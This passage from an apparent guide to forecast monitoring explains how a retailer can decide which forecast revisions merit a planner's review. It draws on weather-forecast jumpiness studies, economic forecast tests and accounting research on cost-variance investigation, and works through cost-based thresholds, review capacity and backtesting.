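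Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, tested both ideas. Weather centres keep changing their models, which makes old forecasts a poor guide to new ones, so he used 23 years of forecasts from a single unchanged version of an American model. He compared its temperature forecasts for about 1.5 km above the ground with the actual temperatures on 2,070 days, all between January and March. Extrapolating the trend had little value, and the disagreement between recent runs gave only a little information about accuracy.

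Later work on European forecasts found much the same. *"Jumpiness" of the ECMWF and Met Office EPS Control and Ensemble-Mean Forecasts* (Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, 2009) covered 18 months and found only a weak link between jumps and error. In their workshop paper, Zsótér and colleagues grouped nine summer months of forecasts by the number of jumps in a row, from none to three. The groups differed little in average error. Sorting the same forecasts by ensemble spread, which is how much the model runs within a single forecast disagree, separated accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones much better.

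Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks*, measured how far a storm's predicted position moved sideways between runs 12 hours apart. They used three forecasting systems, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the UK Met Office and the American national centre, and 139 sequences of at least six forecasts from the 2019 to 2021 seasons. For forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, the correlation between the latest change and the new forecast's error ranged from −0.01 to 0.42. The correlation between that error and the spread among the ensemble's forecasts ranged from 0.27 to 0.67, and spread was the better guide in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

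Errors in the older forecasts can make large changes look like a sign of error. When the researchers averaged both the changes and the errors over a whole sequence, so that the older forecasts' errors were included, the correlation rose to between 0.54 and 0.67. A sequence that starts far from the truth has to move a long way to reach it, so large changes and large old errors go together even if every new forecast is sound. When the researchers subtracted the overall movement from first forecast to last, leaving mainly the back-and-forth changes, the correlation fell to between −0.30 and −0.01. A retailer that tests its revisions against an average of old and new errors would find the same positive correlation and could easily conclude, wrongly, that a large change means the new forecast is likely to be wrong.

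Richardson and colleagues also found that the average change between runs was about equal to the average improvement in accuracy from one run to the next. Sound forecasts should show this pattern, here in a form that applies to whole distributions. The match didn't hold for individual storms.

Jumps can still reveal a weakness in a system as a whole. The jumpiest storms were different for each centre, which suggests that the jumps came more from the systems than from the weather. The American system jumped more than the other two until September 2020, when an upgrade gave it more model runs and a wider, more realistic spread. After that, the three did not differ significantly in how much they jumped. A retailer might likewise learn of a weakness in its forecasting system from a rise in the average size of its revisions, even if it can't tell which forecasts are wrong.

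### When persistence does carry information

In *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) take a more favourable view of comparing runs. They used a Météo-France system that runs four times a day. Each run consists of 17 simulations, and the forecast probability of heavy rain is the share of simulations that produce it. They compared a year of forecasts with observed rainfall within 25 km of 164 weather stations, which gave 59,368 pairs.

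One study took the last forecast run of the day and counted how many of the three earlier runs had also shown a risk of rain above a given amount. A run counted as showing a risk if at least one of its simulations exceeded that amount. For most amounts of rain, risks that appeared only in the last run came true less often than forecast. Risks that appeared in all four runs came true more often than forecast. For 30 mm of rain in a day, the study's statistical correction raised a 20% probability to 30% if every run showed the risk, and cut it to almost zero if only the last run did.

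This conflicts less with the earlier studies than it first appears to, because the researchers asked different questions. Hamill, Zsótér and Richardson asked whether the size of a change predicts the size of the error, while Marchal and colleagues asked whether a stated probability should be adjusted for its history. The adjustment made probabilities match observed frequencies more closely but didn't make the forecasts better at separating wet days from dry ones.

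Noise could plausibly explain the French result. If each simulation were an independent draw, an event with a true probability of 5% would be missing from 42% of 17-simulation runs. When it appears in one simulation, the forecast rises from 0% to 6%, partly by luck. Shrinking a new risk is then right for the same reason that it is right to shrink the kettle's revision when the slope is −0.2. Marchal and colleagues suggest that persistence may have made up for the small number of simulations. Noise may not explain the whole result, because pooling all four runs into one larger forecast left similar biases.

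ECMWF advises treating each run as one possible outcome within a larger ensemble of the latest and recent runs. A retailer can do something similar with noisy forecasts by giving earlier ones some weight. It should be more careful about assuming that a forecast is sound because it persists. Weather runs start from fresh observations, so a risk that appears in four of them has passed something like four tests. A retailer's forecast of 1,000 cases of water will also appear in four runs if the data feed is still counting single bottles as cases.

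These studies show that when a forecasting system is working properly, a large change is a poor reason to distrust the new forecast. They don't measure how well a threshold would catch a broken input, because none of them labelled individual forecasts as faulty or sound.

### Evidence from economic forecasts

Economists can test revisions without waiting for the outcome. The error of today's forecast equals the sum of all later revisions plus any surprise left at the end. If today's revision doesn't predict the error, it shouldn't predict the next revision either. A forecast that has just gone up should be as likely to go down next time as to go up again. *Forecast Jumpiness* (Hewson, 2017) gives trainee users of weather forecasts the same baseline, which is that half of all sets of three consecutive forecasts will show a trend and half a reversal.

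*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so forecasters who had raised a forecast tended to raise it again. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to their consensus. The forecasters absorbed news slowly, which is consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes.

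Forecasting software can be as slow to adjust as a person protecting a reputation, because many methods smooth past sales so that one odd week doesn't distort the forecast. The forecast that most needs a planner's attention may then be one that has changed too little, and lowering the threshold is a clumsy way to find it.

Fault noise has the opposite effect on successive revisions, because a random fault pushes the forecast up one week and its disappearance pulls it down the next. If every forecast contains independent fault noise of 4 units and news of 8 units arrives between runs, successive revisions have a correlation of −16 / 96, or −0.17. With normal distributions, about 55% of revisions would reverse the previous one, instead of 50%. The retailer can check this with three forecasts for the same month, before that month begins. The check misses faults that stay in place, since they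 don't cause reversals.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) regressed the eventual error on the revision, using the average forecast of a group of professional economists. They found a positive slope, meaning that when the average rose, the outcome tended to be higher still. They attributed this to costly or noisy information, which reaches the average forecast gradually. Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020) then ran the regression on individual forecasters as well as on the consensus. Individuals typically overreacted, giving a negative slope, while the consensus underreacted.

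Individual forecasts can overreact to news while their average underreacts. Suppose many forecasters each see the same news mixed with their own independent noise, and the noise has the same variance as the news. The best response is to move by half of what one sees. If everyone moves by 60%, individual forecasts overshoot, and regressing their errors (outcome minus forecast) on their revisions gives a slope of −0.17. Averaging the forecasts cancels the noise, so the average moves by only 60% of the real news and its slope is +0.67.

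The retailer should therefore run its test on the same forecasts that the rule will check. A category total could pass the test even if many of its item forecasts are faulty, because the items' independent faults largely cancel in the total while the effect of news common to all of them remains. The same caution applies to a system that averages models using different information, because each model may overreact while the published average moves too little.

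### Faults that jump and faults that stay silent

Whatever the regressions show, a threshold can catch only faults that move the forecast. Sorting faults by their effect on the revision shows the retailer where it needs other checks:

| Fault | Usual effect on the revision | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| The feed changes from cases to bottles | Large jump | Compare recorded units with the product list |
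| The system loads a sales file twice | Jump, or several smaller steps | Look for repeated transaction numbers |
| The sales feed freezes | Little or no change | Check the date of the newest sale |
| Nobody enters a planned event | No change | Compare the event calendar with the forecasts |
| The forecast is always 20% too high | No change | Average the signed errors |

Whether a fault changes a forecast enough to trigger review depends partly on the forecasting method. Suppose the kettle sells 25 a week, and the system forecasts next week's sales with a weight of 0.2 on the latest week's sales and 0.8 on its previous forecast. A duplicated file turns 25 sales into 50. The forecast rises to 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30, an increase of 20%, which is below the 25% threshold. If the duplication continues, the next two forecasts are 34 and 37, increases of 13% and 9%. Recorded sales have doubled,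 but no single revision crosses the threshold. Slow drift of this kind needs its own detection method. In this case, a check on transaction numbers would find the fault on the first day.

A frozen feed is harder to notice because the system keeps receiving the same old sales and producing much the same forecast. The retailer should check the date of the newest sale in the data, since a file can arrive on time every morning with last month's figures in it. If the feed repeats old figures under new dates, the date check won't reveal the problem, and the retailer has to look for sales that are identical from one week to the next across many items. In systems that treat missing days as zero sales, a feed that stops altogether makes forecasts collapse, and the threshold will catch it.

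To find events that a forecast omits, the retailer needs a list of its own decisions, such as promotions, price changes and products it plans to drop. The check flags items that have an event on the list but no matching change in the forecast. It would catch the garden chair that the retailer is about to drop, because the chair's forecast hasn't moved. It will miss any event that nobody wrote down.

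A constant bias shows up in the average error. Suppose the system forecasts 120 toasters every month when sales average 100, with a standard deviation of 20. After four months the average error is around −20 with a standard error of 10, which is large enough to investigate. The average must keep the sign of each error, because averaging only their sizes would mix bias with ordinary unpredictability. In the regression of new error on revision, a bias shared by all items appears in the constant a and does not change the slope b, so an analyst who reads only the slope will miss it.

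Fixing a silent fault can also trigger a flag. If a frozen feed restarts after two months, the forecasts catch up all at once. Similarly, if the faulty bottled water forecast of 1,000 cases has become the reference, correcting the units lowers the forecast to 100, a revision of −90%. The flagged forecast is sound, so the planner should leave it at 100 and find any order the retailer placed based on the 1,000.

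## Setting the threshold from costs, capacity or tolerated error

A retailer that finds its large forecast revisions tend to accompany faults still has to decide how large a revision should trigger a planner's review. The most complete method is to compare the cost of reviews with the losses they prevent. Managers who can't estimate those losses in money can instead base the threshold on the hours their planners have for reviews, or on how many errors of one kind they will accept.

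### When a review is worth its cost

Let q be the probability that a forecast is faulty, given its revision. A review costs c, an unrepaired fault costs L, and reviewers repair a share r of the faults they are sent. If nobody reviews the forecast, the expected loss is qL. If somebody does, the retailer pays c and still loses L on the faults that the reviewer fails to repair, which comes to c + q(1 − r)L. The review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, and that simplifies to

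q × r × L > c

Suppose a planner costs $60 an hour and takes 20 minutes to look into a flagged forecast, so c is $20. (The three minutes assumed earlier for working through the whole range would only allow a glance.) If an unrepaired fault costs $500 in lost sales or surplus stock and planners repair 80% of the faults they see, reviewing a faulty forecast saves an average of 0.8 × $500 = $400. A review breaks even when q is 20 / 400, or 5%.

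By this standard, a list with 25% precision is good, because each review costs $20 and saves $100 on average.

L should include only the losses that a review would prevent. If a warehouse manager would cancel half the absurd orders anyway, L is half as large. If a fault persists until somebody finds it, L also includes the losses in the following weeks. The rule also assumes that reviewers do no harm. If they spoiled 2% of the sound forecasts they opened, at a cost of $500 each, a wasted review would cost $30 on average, and the break-even probability would rise to 7.3%.

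Accountants reached nearly the same rule in 1961. Factories set a standard cost for each operation, and accountants call the difference between the actual and standard cost a cost variance. A large variance may be due to a fault or to chance, and investigating it costs money. Gribbin (1989) recounts in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances and Their Effects* that Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke proposed investigating when C < (1 − p)L, where C is the cost of investigating, L is the benefit of correcting the process, and p is the probability that the process is working normally. This is the retailer's rule with a repair rate of 100%. Other writers had recommended control charts to accountants, but Duvall (1967) objected in *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* that such procedures do not explicitly include the cost or benefit of an investigation.

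### The retailer's threshold

To apply the rule, the retailer needs to know q for each size of revision. Suppose again that 200 of its 10,000 forecasts are faulty. Suppose too that standardised revisions follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for sound forecasts and 4 for faulty ones. (These figures are invented, and a real retailer would have to estimate its own from records.) The threshold then follows in four steps:

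1. Before anyone looks at the revision, the odds that a forecast is faulty are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49.
2. A standardised revision of z multiplies those odds by the height of the faulty curve at z divided by the height of the sound curve. For these two curves the ratio is ¼ × e^(z²/2 − z²/32), or ¼ × e^(15z²/32). The ¼ is there because the faulty curve is four times as wide and so a quarter as high in the middle.
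3. The break-even probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so the threshold is where 1/49 × ¼ × e^(15z²/32) = 1/19.
4. That makes e^(15z²/32) equal to 196/19, or 10.3. Taking logarithms gives 15z²/32 = 2.33, and z = 2.23.

The retailer should therefore review any forecast that has moved by more than 2.23 times its usual revision, in either direction.

The first step is easy to leave out. Gribbin reports that in 1969 Dyckman criticised the 1961 rule for ignoring prior information, such as a manager's experience of how often a process goes wrong. If the retailer assumed that faulty and sound forecasts were equally common, even a forecast that hadn't changed would seem to have a 20% chance of being faulty, and the rule would send all 10,000 forecasts to a planner.

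The table compares the result with other thresholds. The loss from faults includes the 20% of flagged faults that planners fail to repair. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Threshold | Flags | False alarms | Missed errors | Cost of reviews | Loss from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 9,800 | 0 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,451 | 1,309 | 58 | $29,000 | $43,400 | $72,400 |
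| 2 | 569 | 446 | 77 | $11,400 | $50,600 | $62,000 |
| 2.23 | 368 | 252 | 85 | $7,400 | $53,800 | $61,200 |
| 2.5 | 228 | 122 | 94 | $4,600 | $57,400 | $62,000 |
| 3 | 117 | 26 | 109 | $2,300 | $63,700 | $66,100 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In the row for a threshold of 2, for example, about 4.6% of sound forecasts (446) and 62% of faulty ones (123) change by more than the threshold and go to review. These 569 reviews cost $11,400. The 77 faulty forecasts below the threshold cost $38,300, and the roughly 25 that planners review but don't repair cost another $12,300.

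Reviewing everything costs more than twice as much as reviewing nothing, because the retailer would spend $200,000 to prevent $80,000 of losses. The best threshold costs $61,200 a week, which is $38,800 less than reviewing nothing. If the retailer knew which 200 forecasts were faulty, it could review only those for $4,000, lose $20,000 on the ones that planners failed to repair, and pay $24,000 in all. No choice of threshold can close the gap between $24,000 and $61,200, because most of it comes from the 85 faults whose revisions look ordinary.

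Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on how likely forecasts near it are to be faulty. If 252 of 368 flags are false alarms, the overall precision of 31% doesn't show whether the threshold is too high or too low, because it is an average over all flags. Forecasts that have moved by four times their usual revision are faulty 90% of the time, and they raise that average. A forecast just over the threshold has only a 5% chance of being faulty, so reviewing it is barely worth the cost, and reviewing one just below the threshold would not be.

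Choosing the threshold that minimizes the combined number of false alarms and missed faults treats a wasted $20 review as if it were as bad as a lost chance to save $400. That threshold is 3.36, where a forecast is as likely to be faulty as sound. False alarms almost disappear, but 120 faults go unflagged and the total cost rises to $69,600.

### Which inputs matter most

The total cost varies by less than 2% between thresholds of 2 and 2.5, so the retailer needs only a rough estimate of the loss from an unrepaired fault. If it believes the loss is $1,000 when the true figure is $500, it will set the threshold at 1.86 and pay about 4% more than it needs to. If it believes the loss is $250, it will set the threshold at 2.56 and pay about 2% more. The threshold moves so little because the odds of a fault rise steeply as revisions grow.

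An error in estimating the usual revision costs more. If the retailer underestimates it, so that the standardised revisions of sound forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, false alarms at a threshold of 2.23 rise from 252 to about 1,340. This adds nearly $22,000 a week.

Gribbin also found, for cost variances, that assuming the wrong standard deviation can add much more cost than assuming the wrong distribution shape. He calculated the cost over twelve months of an investigation rule whose cut-off depends on the assumed distribution, under both correct and wrong assumptions. In one case, the true standard deviation was $10 and the cost was $121. Assuming a standard deviation of $30 raised the cost to $238. Assuming a normal distribution when the true one was skewed added no more than $11 in any of the cases he calculated.

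That is reassuring, because real deviations often aren't normal. Gribbin studied weekly labour cost variances, expressed as percentages, from a factory's fourteen production departments, and twelve departments failed both of his tests for normality. But the skewed curves had fairly ordinary tails, and several departments had far more extreme weeks than those curves would produce.

For the retailer, extreme revisions of sound forecasts come mainly from news. Suppose 2% of its sound forecasts respond to promotions and heatwaves, and their revisions are as widely spread as those of faulty forecasts. Then only about half of even the largest revisions come from faulty forecasts. False alarms rise from 252 to about 350, and precision falls to 25%. The best threshold hardly changes, from 2.23 to 2.25, because revisions caused by news and by faults become common at the same size. Planners would have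 a longer list to review, but raising the threshold wouldn't help.

### How simple rules performed in accounting

Koehler (1967), in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, wrote that accountants commonly treated a 10% variance as significant and chose such cut-offs by intuition, judgement and experience. He invented data for 1,000 performances of one operation, with a known cause for each, and compared the 10% cut-off with several statistical methods. All the statistical methods gave better control, and the best was one he had designed himself, which took account of how common each cause was. The comparison somewhat favoured the statistical methods, because he calculated their limits from the same data on which he tested them but did not adjust the 10% cut-off.

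By the 1970s accountants had much more elaborate models, which Kaplan (1975) reviewed in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances*. According to Gribbin, he sorted them by whether they used one observation or several, and by whether they included the costs and benefits of investigating. Kaplan's own model, one of the most complex, updates the probability of a fault after every observation and compares the cost of investigating now with the cost of waiting for more evidence. For the retailer, waiting is worth considering if the next forecast run arrives before the order goes out. A jump caused by noise may have disappeared by then, and if it hasn't, the retailer can still review it before ordering.

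Magee's *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models* (1976) tested whether complex investigation rules were worth using. According to Gribbin, Magee simulated seven rules and added up the operating and investigation costs under each. Kaplan's model was the cheapest of the six that a manager could use in practice, but investigating every cost that exceeded the standard by more than two standard deviations was nearly as cheap.

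Gribbin's own tables for two of Magee's cases give an idea of the amounts. In one, a process that works properly one month has a 90% chance of still working properly the next. When it goes wrong, monthly costs rise by $50 on average. Costs have a standard deviation of $20 either way, and an investigation costs $60. These are the average yearly totals when costs are normally distributed:

| Rule | Yearly cost |
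|---|---|
| Investigate every cost above standard | $446 |
| Investigate above 10% over standard | $323 |
| Investigate above 1 standard deviation | $229 |
| Investigate above 2 standard deviations | $151 |
| Dyckman's model, which updates the probability of a fault | $161 |
| Know the true state of the process | $127 |

The table shows that the two-standard-deviation rule was good enough, but not that it is better than Dyckman's model, because each average comes from 200 simulated years and has a standard error of around $10. The rule flags 69% of the months in which the process is out of order but only 2% of the others, and if it misses a problem in March, it will probably flag it in April. In Gribbin's other case, where the process broke down more often, Dyckman's model was slightly cheaper ($415 against $434).

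Simulations rely on assumptions that a real factory may not meet. Gribbin also summarises a field experiment by Jacobs (1978), who compared six models on actual materials usage and found no consistent winner, although models that used several observations did somewhat better as a group. Hoang and Quick (1993), in *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*, point out another problem with Kaplan's model, which assumes that an investigator can always return the process to normal. An investigator cannot do this if costs have risen because a supplier raised its prices. The equivalent in forecasting is a large revision caused by real news.

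### When the number of reviews is fixed

Many managers know how many planners they have but little else that would help them set a threshold. They can rank the forecasts by standardised revision and review as many as time allows, starting with the largest. Two planners who each work 38 hours a week can do 228 reviews of 20 minutes, which sets the threshold at 2.5 in the main example.

This rule needs no estimate of the loss from a fault or of how common faults are. It requires only that larger revisions be more likely to come from faults. It also keeps the workload predictable, whereas a fixed threshold can produce a very long list in the week of a heatwave. However, the capacity may be wrong, and the ranking does not show whether it is.

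The cost rule can help show whether more review capacity is worth paying for. At a standardised revision of 2.5, a forecast has an 8.7% chance of being faulty, so one more review would save about 0.087 × $400 = $35 and cost $20. Raising the number of reviews from 228 to 368 a week would cost $2,800 and prevent about $3,600 of losses, so the retailer would gain only about $800 a week from the extra planning hours. The case for hiring would be much stronger if one more review saved $200.

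A fixed number of reviews can also be too large. In a quiet week, only 150 forecasts may be worth reviewing, and any further reviews would waste the planners' time. A sensible rule is to review the highest-ranked forecasts first and stop when the planners run out of either hours or forecasts above 2.23. If reviews vary in length, the retailer should rank forecasts by expected saving per minute of review, since three quick reviews may save more than one slow one.

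### When the number of missed errors is limited

Sometimes nobody is willing to estimate what a faulty forecast costs. A hospital pharmacy that forecasts demand for a vital medicine, for example, may prefer to set a limit on how many faulty forecasts it can tolerate and then find the threshold that meets that limit. Managers and regulators can discuss such a limit directly.

A limit on unflagged faults can be far more expensive than it seems. Suppose the retailer allows at most 50 unflagged faults a week. It then has to flag 75% of its faulty forecasts, which requires a threshold of 1.27 and about 2,130 reviews, and raises the total cost from $61,200 to $82,700. A limit of 20 requires a threshold of 0.50 and 6,200 reviews. The total cost is then about $152,000, well above the cost of reviewing nothing.

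A limit also implies a cost for an unrepaired fault. At a threshold of 1.27, a forecast has a 1.1% chance of being faulty, so a $20 review is worthwhile only if an unrepaired fault costs at least about $2,300. Managers who set the limit at 50 can check whether that figure is plausible. It might be far too low for a vital medicine and is probably too high for kettles.

The wording of the limit matters too. Because planners repair only 80% of the faults they see, at least 40 of the 200 will remain even if they review everything. If the retailer promised to let no more than 30 faulty forecasts through, it could not keep that promise at any threshold without improving the reviews or reducing the number of faults.

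### When the rate of false alarms is fixed

Control charts instead limit the share of normal observations that raise an alarm. To flag only 1% of its sound forecasts, the retailer would set the threshold at 2.58, which would produce 98 false alarms a week.

This approach is attractive because the retailer needs only a record of ordinary revisions. Faults are rare and hard to identify, so a new system may have no reliable figures on them for months. Planners can also say from the start how many wasted reviews they will accept.

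But a threshold set from a fixed rate does not adjust to the number of faulty forecasts. The cost rule would raise the threshold from 2.23 to 3.15 if only 20 of the 10,000 forecasts were faulty, and lower it to 1.17 if 1,000 were. The threshold under the 1% rule would stay at 2.58 in both cases.

Software defaults often imply a false-alarm rate that nobody has calculated. Infor's *Forecast Alarms*, a guide to the company's planning software, describes an alarm for periods in which demand differs from the forecast by more than a chosen multiple of the "forecast MAD". It suggests a multiple of about 3 and advises users to consider how much manual work the alarms will create. In forecasting software, MAD usually means the mean absolute deviation, the average size of the errors ignoring their signs. If the errors are normally distributed, the MAD is about 0.80 standard deviations, so a multiple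 of 3 puts the threshold at 2.39 standard deviations, and about 1 in 60 ordinary errors will exceed it. The same multiple would produce about 163 false alarms if applied to revisions in the main example.

MAD also stands for median absolute deviation, the robust measure used to calculate the kettle's usual revision of 7.4 units. Three median absolute deviations equal only 2.02 standard deviations, so about 1 in 23 sound forecasts would exceed a threshold set there. An analyst who used this measure by mistake would raise 420 false alarms a week instead of 163.

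Percentage thresholds are harder to translate into a number of reviews. Oracle's *Predefined Demand Planning Exceptions* lists eleven alerts, nine of which trigger at a deviation of 20%. The alerts compare forecasts with sales, budgets or other forecasts, and sales with last year's, but none compares a forecast with its previous version. One tests each item for each customer and week, while another tests a whole category of products over a longer period. If a single item typically deviates by 30%, about half of all items will exceed 20%. For a category of 100 such items of equal size that vary independently, the typical deviation is 3%, and a deviation of 20% would practically never happen by chance. The same default would therefore flag more items than planners could handle but almost no categories. Before adopting a default, a retailer can apply it to the last few months of forecasts and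 count the flags.

### Different thresholds for different items

The main example assumes that every fault costs $500, which is unrealistic. Suppose an unrepaired fault costs $2,750 on the retailer's 1,000 most valuable items and $250 on the other 9,000, so that the average is still $500. If faults are equally common in both groups, the cost rule gives a threshold of 1.12 for the valuable items and 2.56 for the rest. Planners do about 460 reviews instead of 368, more than half of them on the valuable items, and the total cost falls from $61,200 to $56,100. This saves $5,100 a week, much more than the retailer could save by adjusting a single threshold between 2 and 2.5.

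American defence contracts show what happens without such a division. Contractors had to explain in writing any departure from a project's planned cost or schedule that exceeded a threshold. Hoang and Quick quote a 1979 industry survey that found that using one threshold for a contract's whole life tends to emphasise minor variances in cheap items and overlook major ones in expensive items. Many contracts therefore combined a percentage with a dollar amount. In one policy letter, the Air Force suggested requiring an explanation only when a variance exceeded both a percentage, such as 10%, and a minimum dollar amount.

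Rises and falls may need separate thresholds as well. A forecast that is too high might cost the retailer $800 because it must sell the extra stock at a loss, while one that is too low might cost $200 because it misses only a few sales before the next delivery. The cost rule would then flag rises above 1.98 and falls below −2.67, saving about $1,300 a week compared with using 2.23 for both. For a product that customers cannot easily replace, a forecast that is too low could cost more than one that is too high.

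Timing also affects the loss, L. Schick and Maybell (1968), in *When Budget Variances Warrant Investigation by Engineering Project Management*, proposed limits for engineering projects that depend on how much time and budget remain, since an investigation near the end of a project can save little. For a retailer's forecasts, the effect of timing is almost the reverse. A fault in next month's forecast will go into an order on Friday, whereas the retailer has several more chances to find a fault in the forecast for six months ahead. L is therefore larger for near months, and their threshold should be lower. Once the order can no longer be changed, L drops to almost nothing.

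More groups mean fewer records for estimating each threshold, and planners may lose track of why one item is on the list and another isn't. Two or three value bands usually give most of the benefit.

### A quick check for doubtful cases

The retailer can also vary how thoroughly a planner reviews a changed forecast. US law varies its scrutiny of weapons programmes in a similar way. Hoang and Quick explain that, under the Nunn–McCurdy amendment, Congress must receive a report if a programme's unit cost exceeds its baseline by more than 15%. If the excess is more than 25%, the Secretary of Defense must assure Congress that the programme is essential and that its managers can still control the cost.

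Suppose a three-minute glance at a forecast costs the retailer $3. In that time a planner recognises 60% of faulty forecasts as suspicious, along with 10% of sound ones, and passes the suspicious ones on for a full review. The two kinds of review then have these expected gains:

full review: $400q − $20

quick check: 0.6q × $400 − $3 − $20 × [0.6q + 0.1(1 − q)] = $230q − $5

A quick check is worthwhile once q exceeds 2.2%, and a full review is better above 8.8%. Quick checks cover standardised revisions from about 1.8 to 2.5. About 655 forecasts fall in this range, and about 78 of them go on to a full review. The total cost is about $59,500, which is $1,700 less than with the single threshold.

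The gain depends on how well the quick check separates faulty from sound forecasts. If planners passed on 40% of sound forecasts instead of 10%, the quick check would be the best choice only when q was between about 4.7% and 5.5%. If they passed on 50%, it would never be the best choice. The retailer can measure how accurate the quick check is by giving some forecasts both kinds of review.

Accountants have studied this choice too. A dissertation, *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models*, added partial investigation to the usual options of a full investigation or none, because managers with little time or money often want something in between. *The value of multiple testing in cost variance investigation* (1993) examined how an investigator should look for the fault and concluded that the best investigation generally uses more than one test. For the retailer, a planner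 might first compare the units in the sales feed with the product list, then look for a promotion, and only then call the supplier. The easier checks settle many cases without a call.

### How organisations choose in practice

Hoang and Quick wanted to know whether anyone used the accounting models. They interviewed six people who set or worked with thresholds on major US defence contracts and read nine contractors' descriptions of their own management systems. None of the interviewees knew of the models. They relied on experience or copied the thresholds from an earlier contract, and one said that the two sides had agreed on thresholds on the back of his business card. The contractors' documents were no more helpful. One had more than 300 pages, including four on analysing variances, but nothing on how to choose the threshold.

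Six interviews are too few to show how common this was, even within the armed forces. Hoang and Quick blame a lack of training and propose teaching people the models. Magee had already offered another explanation, that a sensible manager may prefer a simple rule. His simulation showed that the complex models could save little, and he added that the choice depends on how the organisation judges the manager. A manager judged on how often costs stay within budget has different reasons to investigate from one judged on total costs.

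Hoang and Quick cite a 1984 study of twelve defence contractors and twelve government programme offices. The contractors, who had to write the explanations, complained that tight thresholds left them too little time for the actual work. The government staff who read the explanations cared more about the quality of the analysis than about the threshold.

A retailer can face the same conflict. If the head of planning pays for reviews and the warehouse pays for surplus stock, the head of planning has a reason to review nothing, at a total cost of $100,000 a week, and the warehouse has a reason to ask for everything to be reviewed, at a total cost of $220,000 a week. Both costs should come out of the budget of the person who sets the threshold.

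## Estimating false alarms and missed errors from records

The threshold of 2.23 depends on the number of faulty forecasts (200 in 10,000) and on how much more widely their revisions are spread than those of sound forecasts (four times). A real retailer would not know either figure at the start. It can estimate both from past forecasts, but only if it also reviews some forecasts that the rule would have let through.

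### Replaying old forecasts

Before adopting a threshold, the retailer can apply it to last year's forecasts and count the flags. Analysts call this backtesting. It takes five steps:

1. Collect every forecast as the system generated it, along with its reference forecast at the time.
2. Calculate the standardised revisions, using only earlier weeks to work out each item's usual revision.
3. Apply several thresholds, such as 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and count the flags in each week.
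4. Ask reviewers to label a selection of the forecasts as faulty or sound.
5. For each threshold, plot the number of reviews against the number of missed errors.

The counts from step 3 show the workload without any labels. The retailer should look at the busiest weeks as well as the average, since an average of 368 flags a week could mean 250 in most weeks and 1,000 a week in November and December.

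If the reference is the last forecast that a planner approved, the threshold also affects later revisions. Suppose the kettle's forecast goes from 100 to 112 and then to 125. With a threshold of 10 units, a planner reviews and approves 112, then reviews 125 because it is 13 higher. With a threshold of 20 units, nobody reviews 112, so the reference is still 100 when the forecast reaches 125, and the planner does one review instead of two. The replay therefore has to work through the weeks in order for each threshold instead of reusing the revisions in the old log.

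The reviewers in step 4 should see only what a planner could have known on the day, so the retailer has to keep old versions of its promotion calendar and product list. The reviewers shouldn't know which forecasts the rule flagged. They also shouldn't see the later sales, because a reviewer who knows that a shop sold 20 kettles will easily find reasons why a forecast of 100 was foolish.

The slope of the plot in step 5 shows how far to lower the threshold. In the main example, lowering it from 3 to 2.5 takes about 7 extra reviews for each extra fault flagged. Going from 2.5 to 2.23 takes 16, from 2.23 to 2 takes 25, and from 2 to 1.5 takes 49. A review costs $20 and reviewing a faulty forecast saves $400, so the retailer should stop lowering the threshold when flagging one more fault takes 20 extra reviews.

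### Verdicts exist only for flagged forecasts

Step 4 is still necessary when planners keep a log of their verdicts, because they review only the flagged forecasts. A log kept at a threshold of 2.23 can show what a threshold of 2.5 would have done, but not a threshold of 2, because the planners never reviewed the forecasts between 2 and 2.23. A retailer that starts with a high threshold will therefore never learn from its log that the threshold should be lower. It is better to start low, accept too many reviews for a few weeks, and then raise the threshold.

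Even for flagged forecasts, the log records whether planners repaired them, which may differ from whether they were faulty. If planners repair only 80% of the 115 flagged faults, the log shows 92 faults in 368 reviews, which gives a precision of 25% instead of the true 31%.

Medical researchers face the same gap. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* used electronic rules to flag medical records that might contain a missed diagnosis, and experts then read a selection of the flagged records. The experts found missed opportunities in 39 of 82 records of patients with dizziness and in 31 of 104 with abdominal pain, so precision was 48% and 30%. For dizziness, a machine-learning model then correctly classified 36 of the 39 real cases and 40 of the 43 false alarms. Because all these figures come from flagged records, they don't measure how many missed diagnoses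 the rules failed to flag, and a better model for sorting the flagged records can't find those.

### Using sales figures instead

Sales figures arrive for every item, unlike reviewers' verdicts, so they are a good way to find silent faults. If the forecast for the discontinued garden chair is 100 and sales are zero, the gap is a reason to check the forecast.

Smaller faults are much harder to detect. Suppose the kettle's forecast errors normally have a standard deviation of 20 units. A fault that moves the forecast by 15 units is about 2.03 times the usual revision of 7.4 units, so it stays below the threshold of 2.23. That fault raises the chance of an error of more than 40 units from about 5% to 11%. About 1 in 113 unflagged forecasts is faulty. If all the faults were like this one, about 2% of the unflagged forecasts with errors that large would be faulty. The retailer can use large errors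 to decide which forecasts to examine, but it shouldn't count them as missed errors.

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the system forecasts 100 kettles when customers want 160, and the shop stocks 110. It sells all 110, and the recorded error is 10 instead of 60. The recorded error can also be too small when the forecast is too high. If the system forecasts 200 kettles when customers want 100, and the shop stocks 200, it may cut the price and sell 170, so the recorded error is −30 instead of −100.

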